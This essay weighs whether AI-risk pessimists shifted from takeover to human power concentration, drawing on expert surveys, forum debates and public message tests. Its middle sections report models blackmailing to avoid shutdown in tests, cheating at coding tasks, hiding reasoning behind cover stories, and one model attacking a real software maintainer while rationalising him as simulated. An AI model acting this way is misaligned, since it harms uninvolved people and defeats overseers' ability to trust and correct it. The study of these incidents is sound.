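MacAskill thought that people in effective altruism and AI safety were still putting far more money and labour into AI safety than into preventing extreme human power concentration. He guessed that it was roughly 10 to 100 times as much, after adjusting for the quality of the work. With a gap that wide, someone who thinks AI takeover is five times as likely as extreme power concentration could still send the next good researcher to work on power concentration. MacAskill called the shift towards power concentration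 partly a correction of this imbalance.

His comments also show that someone can talk less about extinction without becoming less afraid of AI takeover. If AI disempowers humanity, he thinks the chance that the human species will still be alive after 2100 is above 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. Keeping some humans alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so it would be enough if a few AI systems cared slightly about doing it. Someone who accepted the 80% figure could believe there was a 30% chance of AI disempowering humanity, but only a 6% chance of this leading to extinction by the end of the century.

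Other people on the forum disputed this, and one said there were compelling arguments that disempowerment would most likely end in extinction. The disagreement affects how estimates compare. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for extinction within a decade. If only a fifth of AI takeovers killed everyone, and nothing else did, a 10% chance of extinction would require a 50% chance of takeover. So a pessimist who sounds more moderate than Hubinger because they refuse to predict extinction may be no more optimistic about humans keeping control.

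### Researchers without a stake in the prediction

Most AI researchers don't work on catastrophic risk, and their reputations never depended on predicting a machine revolt. So their views can help show whether concern about concentrated human power exists independently of the pessimists, though they can't show that the pessimists changed their position. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace led all four surveys and gives their dates in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

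The 2023 round had 2,778 participants. One question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5%, and very high figures from a minority raised the mean to 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). According to the journal report on that round, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was put.

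Alexander reports that in the 2024 round, with 1,580 researchers, over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This might be a small rise or no change, since 51% had already given that answer to one version of the question in 2023. A fall seems less likely. But each round surveyed a different group of researchers, so even a definite rise would not mean that anyone had changed their mind.

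The wording is also ambiguous. If one man ruled the world forever with an army of obedient robots, nearly all humans would have lost their power, but a human would still be in charge. Some researchers might call that disempowerment of the human species and others might not, so we can't tell from the surveys how much of the 5% or the 16.2% was about machines taking power.

The 2023 survey covered human misuse of power separately. More than half of the respondents thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about AI boosting authoritarian control, and also about misinformation and inequality. So by late 2023, well before Forethought's report on coups, the typical AI researcher gave extinction a fairly small chance and was already worried about what governments might do with AI. Such researchers had no takeover prediction to defend, and any who later joined the debate about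 AI risk already had this worry.

A University College London survey asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them about AI. Karanam, whose team ran it, answers the question in her title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not", and says the findings are very different from the headlines about extinction. This conflicts less with Grace's results than it seems to, because the same researchers can look alarmed or relaxed depending on what they are asked. Someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still say they worry most about misinformation, because it is already here.

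Who is surveyed matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey at Harvard University that used a version of Grace's question. Before the event, the audience gave an average probability of 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers. The wording and answer format differed, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys, but people who attend an event about AI risk are also likely to be worried about it already. The summit surveys have a similar problem, because people rarely become leaders in existential risk unless they think the risk is large.

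More recent studies of experts rank the concentration of human power high among AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts from industry, academia, government and community groups, who gave their views anonymously over three rounds. They chose the three AI risks, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, appearing on 26.8% of the lists, and power centralization came second, with 23.5%. Its second place doesn't mean very much, because the next three risks were within two percentage points of it.

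In the same study, "catastrophic" outcomes include some that fall far short of extinction. According to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, the worldwide collapse of democracy, or financial losses of more than $100 billion, which a bad financial crisis can cause without threatening anyone's life. This 10% is therefore a very different prediction from Hubinger's 10%.

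For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The concerns the researchers raised most often were power concentration and fast progress out of public view, both of which are steps in Davidson's account of how a company's leaders might stage a coup. The interviews are less independent of the recent arguments than they appear, because Douglas had co-written "Gradual Disempowerment" earlier in 2025, and an interviewer's interests can influence what people choose to talk about.

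None of these studies collected estimates of the probability of a lasting human dictatorship, which would be the most useful number for judging the charge. The closest is a forecast about individual countries in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are not already authoritarian, and experts gave about a 25% chance that two of those eight will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that assumption, they expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay at about two, counting China and Russia.

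Two more authoritarian governments would be much less extreme than a few people ruling the world forever, and they might come to power for reasons unrelated to AI. But the forecast can be checked in 2040 against a published index of democracy, while most warnings about power concentration lack such a date and measure. Someone who thinks rapid AI progress will make dictatorship much easier should be willing to forecast a much higher number for rapid progress than for slow progress.

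## Whether takeover predictions weakened

The charge depends on the claim that AI takeover came to look less likely, but people often use "AI takeover" for three different predictions. The first is that AI will improve so suddenly that a single project leaves every rival behind. The second is that AI will cause a disaster by taking its instructions too literally. The third is that capable AI will have harmful goals and will deceive or resist people to pursue them.

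By late 2026, the prediction about misread instructions had held up poorly. The predicted sudden jump had not happened, though the conditions for it may not have existed yet. The prediction about harmful goals had more evidence supporting it than in 2023.

### Instructions taken too literally

In an old parable by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is inside a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws her out of the building. Soares made a similar point in a 2017 talk about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

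In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, generally did what people meant, unlike the genie or the broom, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He concluded that Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), should probably think alignment is easier than they had previously thought.

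Many readers took Barnett to mean that MIRI had expected AI not to understand human values, and he added a correction at the top of the post rejecting that reading. His claim was about what MIRI called value identification, which means producing a function people can use to find out how good or bad any outcome is. An AI could understand human values perfectly but give false answers about them, or none, and people would then be unable to use its understanding. GPT-4 did answer when asked, and Barnett thought its judgement was approaching an average person's. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

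As Barnett paraphrases them, the pessimists replied that the hard part had always been getting AI to care about human values. An AI could understand those values without caring about them, just as a fraudster may understand exactly what his victims want. Bensinger had made this point in the title of an essay, "The genie knows but doesn't care", but Barnett reads the essay as describing a genie that cares too much about the badly written goal its makers gave it.

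Barnett's own footnotes show that the pessimists were distinguishing between understanding human intentions and pursuing them before GPT-4. He quotes a 2017 MIRI research agenda, which said that a system able to work out its makers' intentions would also have to be built to pursue them. The agenda compared such a system to humans, who know what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. But it also treated writing down people's intentions as a serious problem, and that problem now looks much easier. Anyone who thought both problems were hard should have become somewhat less worried. Barnett roughly paraphrases MIRI's position as putting 99% of the difficulty in making AI care, and someone who had always believed that would have little reason to change their mind.

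Bensinger did admit one error, which was that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised the remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". That remark now looks wrong, because AI systems have understood English sentences for several years and still do not control Earth's destiny.

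A later reviewer of Barnett's post thought the wider community had been less candid. The reviewer said that people on LessWrong changed their minds between about 2007 and 2023 about whether anyone could safely extract human values, and then attacked Barnett for claims he had not made. Yudkowsky added a disclaimer to the genie story that, in the reviewer's view, "implausibly" denied it was a parable about AI. If the reviewer is right, this was a small but real case of moving the goalposts. But the worry shifted from machines that misunderstand us to machines that don't care about us, and both versions end in AI takeover, not in rule by human dictators.

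### No runaway leader

Sacks based his August 2025 verdict on the prediction of a sudden jump. In the full post, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *David Sacks is correct*, he said the doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave the others "in the dust" and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores on standard tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in areas such as coding or maths. He counted five American companies competing at the frontier.

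The overtaking is good evidence that no rapid takeoff had begun, because a leader whose AI was improving itself should pull further ahead with each version. It is much weaker evidence about whether one will begin. Until AI can do most AI research, we would expect companies with similar staff, chips and methods to stay close together, whether or not a takeoff is coming. Sacks's observations therefore count heavily against predictions of a takeoff from models like those of 2025, but only a little against predictions of one after AI has automated the research. Sacks himself wrote that the situation could change.

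Sacks was also comparing products that the public could use. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had put on sale. A mathematician at Anthropic had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Public test scores do not show such a gap. Still, at least two companies had such models, and by Mills's account neither company's models yet far surpassed humans in virtually every field. Fifteen months after Sacks's post, no project had visibly pulled far ahead of all its rivals.

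This counted against a prediction that most of the safety and governance researchers surveyed in 2020 had already come to consider less likely. Sacks, one of the pessimists' most prominent critics, thought the most likely AI dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power". He therefore ranked a form of power concentration above machine revolt, and he had no failed prediction of his own to defend.

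### Whether friendly behaviour counts as evidence

Barnett returned to the subject in November 2025 with Erdil and Besiroglu, his co-founders at Mechanize. They wrote that their critics believed the company's work would destroy the world. They searched Yudkowsky and Soares's book for evidence that training gives AI strange and dangerous motives. The closest they found was a list of six cases in an online appendix. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had schemed and resorted to blackmail. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, several companies' models had chosen to kill a person to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had regularly cheated on coding tasks. The other three cases were antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and chatbots that had fed people's delusions.

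Yudkowsky and Soares thought that chatbot behaviors such as blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism looked like the work of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answered that these behaviors are very human, and that most chatbots rarely engage in them. The first answer is not very reassuring, because an AI that blackmails people to avoid being switched off is a problem whether its motive is strange or familiar. As one commenter on the essay observed, a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, probably because of ordinary selfishness.

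Their point about rarity is better, especially for the experiments on self-preservation. Researchers design these scenarios to find conditions that bring out bad behaviour, and they may leave a model few other ways to reach its goal. The results show that a model can behave this way, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do so in actual use. Another commenter argued that the experiments were meant to show plausibility, so calling them artificial missed the point. That is fair, but a pessimist who accepts this defence can't also use the rates as forecasts.

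Barnett and colleagues complain that the theory fits any evidence, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a chatbot's friendliness is "just not very much evidence" about its motives, because the company trained it until it was friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

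It can be reasonable to learn less from good behaviour than from bad. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. They expect a model to behave well in some test 90% of the time if alignment is easy and 80% of the time if it is hard. If the model behaves well, their probability that alignment is hard should fall from 50% to 47%. If it behaves badly, the probability should rise to 67%. But they can't treat bad behaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as no evidence. Several years of mostly helpful chatbots should have lowered the pessimists' estimates at least a little, and Barnett and colleagues are right to ask where that reduction is.

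Barnett and colleagues also argued that ordinary engineering was making AI easier to control. OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will fail once an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity, since nobody could correct a mistake after that. Barnett and colleagues replied that there is a wide range between powerless and unstoppable. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to switch off but could not take over the world. They expected AI to spend some time in that middle range, when people could see its failures and correct them.

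### The attack on a software maintainer

A failure of the kind they had in mind happened the following summer. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been running a hacking exercise with AI agents. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs.

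In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm, according to the technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

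AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet. At first the researchers could not tell to what extent the agent had believed its targets were part of a fictional test. If Mythos 5 was honestly mistaken about that, the incident would be evidence of careless testing but not much evidence about the model's goals.

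*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested that excuse. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

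With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Anthropic's Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would do harm.

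These results support the pessimists' reply to Barnett, because the model did not reliably act on its correct answers about right and wrong. They also revive some of the older worry about Mickey's broom, since Mythos 5 seems to have understood the limits well enough when questioned but pursued the assigned task past them. Barnett's observation that language models usually do what users mean still holds for everyday requests, but it seems less reliable for long and difficult ones.

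Mythos 5 often justified the attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid. One was that a project containing an instruction file for AI coding assistants must have an AI maintainer. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that let Mythos 5 continue the task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they describe their evidence for that motive as relatively indirect.

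A drive to finish a task is quite different from the takeover story, in which an AI wants power for itself and hides that wish for years. Pessimists answer that a big enough task could give an AI a reason to take power. MIRI's 2017 agenda imagined a superintelligence that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping people for experiments. Mythos 5's conduct resembles a very small version of that, though the investigation found no evidence of a goal that outlasted the task.

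### How common the behaviour is

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, the same researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
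| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Barnett and colleagues could cite Anthropic's models as evidence. Mythos 5 behaved terribly, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, almost never did the same. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct rather than recognition of the test. OpenAI's rates rose, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Even the 0% is less reassuring than it looks, because when GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles.

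The objection about artificial settings applies to this experiment too, and most strongly to GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of its runs, that model correctly stated that the results it received were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. GPT-5.6 Sol said this in 24% of runs, and the other models in under 10%. The July incident also weakens the objection. Mythos 5 attacked real targets that it had called simulated, and a model that treats real people as part of a simulation is dangerous even if it would never knowingly hurt anyone.

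These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the models were doing hacking exercises with their safeguards off. Each simulated run also began with a summary of failed attempts, which probably made drastic measures more likely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some idea of how rare the serious cases are. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found four. In each, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it. Because the company searched for signs of internet access, it would have missed deception that stayed inside a test. It also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan flagged.

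Some research has favored the optimists. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company, and confirmed no cases. This matters for takeover because a scheming AI would have an obvious reason to sabotage such research.

It is also unclear whether more capable models behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that attack rates rose with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across the three OpenAI models. In another analysis of hacking tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend by capability, and suggested that a model's particular training mattered more. If so, developers can do something about the problem, which is roughly what Barnett and colleagues believe.

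Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the year's incidents as one phenomenon. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he said that only OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their containment, whereas Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident and AISI had done so on purpose. All four failed to monitor their tests.

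### The models that companies held back

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked for without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the company had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help.

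OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra too deceptive to sell, even though the model came after years of the correction that Barnett and colleagues praised. That should not have happened if each generation were reliably easier to control than the last. The decision is hard to dismiss as advertising, because OpenAI gave up a product. An optimist can still fairly say that OpenAI's safeguards worked, since the company caught the problem in testing and kept the model from the public.

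People also have to see what is wrong before they can correct it. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the strongest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI were hard, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. The sources gave two reasons. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hid it or produced a "cover story". One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

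These anonymous accounts are weaker evidence than a published experiment, because they give no rates and outsiders can't examine the systems, but they are stronger evidence than another thought experiment. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. The companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead". So the people closest to the newest models had become more worried about controlling them, which is the opposite of what people who make the goalpost charge assume.

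### The order of events

The table sets the main news about takeover against what pessimists were emphasising at the time.

| Period | News about AI takeover | Emphasis among pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to October 2023 | Mostly good: ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually do what people mean | Christiano's breakdown gives takeover less than half of his total |
| January to June 2025 | Mixed: chatbots remain helpful, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheats at coding and Claude Opus 4 resorts to blackmail in a test | The main papers on gradual disempowerment, coups and extreme power concentration appear |
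| August 2025 to May 2026 | Mostly good: Sacks points to close competition, Barnett and colleagues to better control | Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book on extinction; summit attendees ask for more work on human takeovers |
| July to November 2026 | Mostly bad: the AISI incident, the shelved OpenAI model, staff fears about unreleased ones | Hubinger and others warn publicly of extinction |

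The strongest good news was about instructions, and it came well before the main papers on power concentration. Research takes time, so someone might have begun to doubt takeover when GPT-4 came out and finished a report on coups in 2025. Davidson's remark in April 2025 about the lack of strong evidence for misalignment fits that possibility. But the two fullest critiques of takeover predictions came too late to have prompted his report. Sacks wrote four months after it, and Barnett and colleagues wrote seven months after it.

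The news from the AI labs that spring was not especially good either. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, before the coup report, and Claude Opus 4 in May, after it. It is hard to find a moment in those months when takeover predictions had plainly failed and pessimists needed a new danger.

The summit surveys of early 2026 give the critics more support, because leaders in the field asked for more work on human takeovers during the calmest period in the table. But those leaders still thought the risk of catastrophe was substantial.

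Then the news got worse, and the public warnings were about extinction again. An honest person following the evidence would have changed their warnings this way, and so would a campaigner using whichever danger was in the headlines. In March 2026, four months before the AISI incident, Ng announced that his side had beaten back the extinction message, and he could reasonably have thought that events were going his way too.

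## Why the emphasis changed: insiders' accounts and message tests

Some of the people who changed their emphasis have tried to explain why. Michelle Hutchinson gave the fullest account on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 May 2026, when she asked why longtermists had become so much less focused on human extinction. She counts herself as a longtermist, meaning someone who gives great moral weight to the far future. She recalled that a decade earlier, people who hoped the universe would flourish for trillions of years had very often worked on preventing events that would kill everybody. Now they seemed to her to work much more on dangers that would not wipe humanity out, such as extreme power concentration.

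The change confused her because extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of most attempts to shape the world wear off, often within years. She asked people what had happened, and she separated good reasons for the shift from pressures that might have caused it without justifying it.

### The reasons Hutchinson collected

One reason the emphasis changed was that alignment looked more promising than some people had expected. By 2026, models could work out what someone wanted from a short, vague request, whereas ten years earlier it had seemed possible that AI would not understand human goals at all. When models' goals differed from ours, the difference was often recognisable, as when a model cheats to finish a task. More people were also working on alignment, so one more researcher might make less difference.

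Critics say that pessimists never admit this. It is close to what Barnett argued in 2023, and the same reply applies, that understanding does not imply caring. Two months after Hutchinson posted, Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer, probably to finish a task. The attack was alarming even though that is the kind of recognisable motive she described.

Another reason was the pace of progress. If AI went from nearly useless to superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to work out how to use it for their own ends. If it improved very slowly, governments could adapt. At a steady and fairly fast pace, ambitious people have time to see that controlling AI would be useful and to make plans, but institutions may not have time to stop them. The dictators Bostrom described in 2002 instead needed a machine that arrived suddenly and outclassed everything else. A sceptic could complain that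 dictatorship now follows from both sudden and steady progress, though the newer argument implies that slow progress would be safer.

The people Hutchinson spoke to also thought American government was in worse shape than they had expected it to be when AI became this powerful. The federal government opposed safety laws, which left company executives freer to build up power, and it showed less respect for the separation of powers. She was less convinced that the people running AI companies had turned out to be unusually hungry for power.

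A forecaster who accepted all of this might report almost the same total risk as before, which would look like protecting a conclusion. But the political reason is about power itself, so it would still apply if the news about alignment had been terrible. A critic can dispute it directly, for instance by arguing that American courts still restrain presidents.

Hutchinson called these solid reasons to move some effort from AI takeover to power concentration, but she still doubted that the two risks were similar in size. She also listed influences that might have changed people's minds without being good reasons to do so. The turnover on OpenAI's board had made the ambition of leading figures hard to ignore, even for people who had always known about it in theory. American politics had become more tribal, which made protecting democracy feel urgent. The campaign for safer AI had also attracted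 many people who did not share the longtermists' concern for the far future.

Lots of people find power concentration more plausible than extinction, so it can unite a coalition. Hutchinson thought this gave longtermists "a (perhaps unconscious) incentive to emphasise it more". She was also nervous about her own motives, suspecting that she was partly going along with the general mood without fully understanding the reasons for it. One commenter thought power concentration's appeal to the wider public could explain the whole shift.

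### An admission in public

Hutchinson, an insider, is the critics' best witness. She says that the emphasis changed, that better prospects for alignment helped to change it, and that popularity may have helped too. A reader asked whether she was confusing longtermists with the wider AI safety movement, which had grown and become more mainstream. She said she meant people who had called themselves effective altruists and longtermists for years "but have changed what they've worked on". The hardest part of the charge to establish is that the same people changed their focus, and she simply asserted it.

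However, she was giving an impression, without names or numbers, and other readers remembered the history differently. Tobias Häberli agreed that the shift had happened over about two years, but he thought effective altruists had been unusually focused on extinction just before then. He remembered more discussion a decade earlier of what a good long-term future might look like. If he is right, some of the change was a return to older interests. His organisation, Pivotal, had just announced a fellowship on defence against biological threats that focused more on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects did.

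Another commenter suggested that people who cared most about extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists because the label had become a liability. Longtermists would then seem to have changed their priorities even if nobody had. A third said that he himself had met the extinction arguments first and added other worries as he thought through the possibilities in more detail.

Whatever caused the shift, Hutchinson did not hide it. Her opening summary lists "alignment seeming more promising than it used to" among the possible causes. A forum member who had noticed the same change chose the post for wider attention. Hutchinson told readers that the old danger looked somewhat less likely, that some effort had moved to a new one, and that the motives might not all be good. Someone moving the goalposts would have left out at least the first and last of these points.

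This clears her and anyone who said the same in public, but not everyone she was describing. She said the shift had taken several years and that she had seen little discussion of the reasons for it. A commenter disagreed and linked to a string of earlier posts. He argued that preventing extinction might not be good on balance, a reason to change priorities that has nothing to do with alignment. So at least some of the people who shifted their focus away from extinction may have had no failed prediction to admit.

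If good news about alignment led people to focus more on power concentration, then the autumn's bad news, the attack on the software maintainer and OpenAI's decision to shelve a deceptive model, should have moved some of them back. Critics would be right to suspect anyone who cited the good news in May but ignored the bad news in the autumn.

### What moves the public

The popularity explanation is easier to check than most claims about motive, because campaigners test their messages and publish the results. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues published one of the most detailed tests, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, in November 2025. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion about AI, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

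They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They had written 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method forces people to choose, whereas in an ordinary survey they can call everything important.

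Messages about jobs did best. The three about children came close behind and were the most consistent, all working about equally well. Messages about weapons did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The method only ranks messages against one another, so a theme can come last and still worry many people.

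Trippenbach and colleagues write as insiders, addressing readers in the AI safety community who, like them, "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They still think AI could cause human extinction. But they advise campaigners to start with jobs and children, and then to use the public pressure to win rules that would also help against a catastrophe, such as independent audits and safety tests before a model's release. They admit this might fail, because politicians could settle for something shallow, such as age limits on chatbots.

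This is much of what Ng objected to, and it appeared four months before his letter. He did not name the "UK group" behind the large study he cited, but it was probably Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder new to AI safety, describes the lab's March 2026 trial. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the scores are probably relative to environmental damage, not percentages of people willing to act. By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

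The country, the month and the results on extinction and the environment match Ng's description. His remark about harm to children fits the American test better, so he may have drawn on more than one study.

Ng was also right about the purpose of such research. In its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately". It planned to advise at least two large advocacy organisations and brief at least five major funders.

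### The message nobody seems to have tested

Power concentration was not one of the six themes in the American test. The closest theme was inequality, which did badly overall but appealed more to people aged 25 to 34. Social Change Lab's plan listed job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risks, then "etc". *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives no score for power concentration. The lab may have tested something similar under another name, but there is no published evidence that power concentration outperformed any other theme.

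A message about power concentration might do well if somebody tried it. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. *UK AI Compass*, a British survey and message test from 2026, found the public wary of letting a handful of Silicon Valley companies shape the country's future. But people who distrust rich companies don't necessarily fear a permanent dictatorship, and they may find the threat of a president with an army of obedient drones as remote as that of a rogue superintelligence.

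So a campaign that chose its message purely by popularity would have had little reason to choose power concentration. It would have talked about jobs and children in America, and about data centres and the environment in Britain. Ng expected those messages, along with warnings about AI in warfare.

A critic can reply that pessimists couldn't choose just any message. Someone who has spent ten years warning about a permanent catastrophe can't start campaigning about water bills without appearing to have given up. Among permanent catastrophes, power concentration may well be the easiest to win public support with, and both Hutchinson and an attendee at the February 2026 summit thought it had wider appeal than extinction. The tests don't rule this out, because none of them compared power concentration with extinction. They are evidence only against the idea that pessimists looked for whatever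 would frighten the public most.

Some campaigners do use concentration of power as a message. Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer in *The AI safety movement needs normies* that protests would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, but that these were symptoms of a deeper problem, a group of billionaires "seeking to concentrate an incredible amount of power in their companies". McCoy presented this, an old complaint on the left about corporate dominance, as another form of the worry about extinction.

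John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI risk to ordinary people, was more candid about tactics. He said his main concern was existential risk, but that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination", by which he meant parents' worries about their children and neighbours' worries about data centres. His message clearly differs from his main fear, but that fear has not changed.

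By the summer of 2026, message tests gave campaigners reason to talk about rogue AI again. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in the United States. In the first, people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei worked fairly well in persuading liberals, but not conservatives, that such catastrophes were worth worrying about. Between the rounds, the full extent of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public, and the researchers rewrote the script. The script that worked began with jobs, data centres and children, went on to AI systems that had misbehaved, and only then came to future catastrophe.

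### Advice to say it plainly

Some of the movement's best-known figures had told advocates to do the opposite of what the message tests recommended. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urged people who feared extinction to say so "loudly and often". He published it that summer, about two and a half months before his book with Yudkowsky came out. He thought that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment and will treat the danger as shameful or eccentric if the speaker does.

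He described a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought about AI. The boldest claim anyone made was that future systems might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that there were bigger worries, such as a superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

Soares also blamed timidity for the governor's veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. He described the bill as more or less a demand for annual safety reports, although it also called for safety plans and outside audits. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for an attempt by big companies to shut out competitors, because nobody who expected everyone to die would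 ask only for annual reports. He accepted that the veto fitted both explanations.

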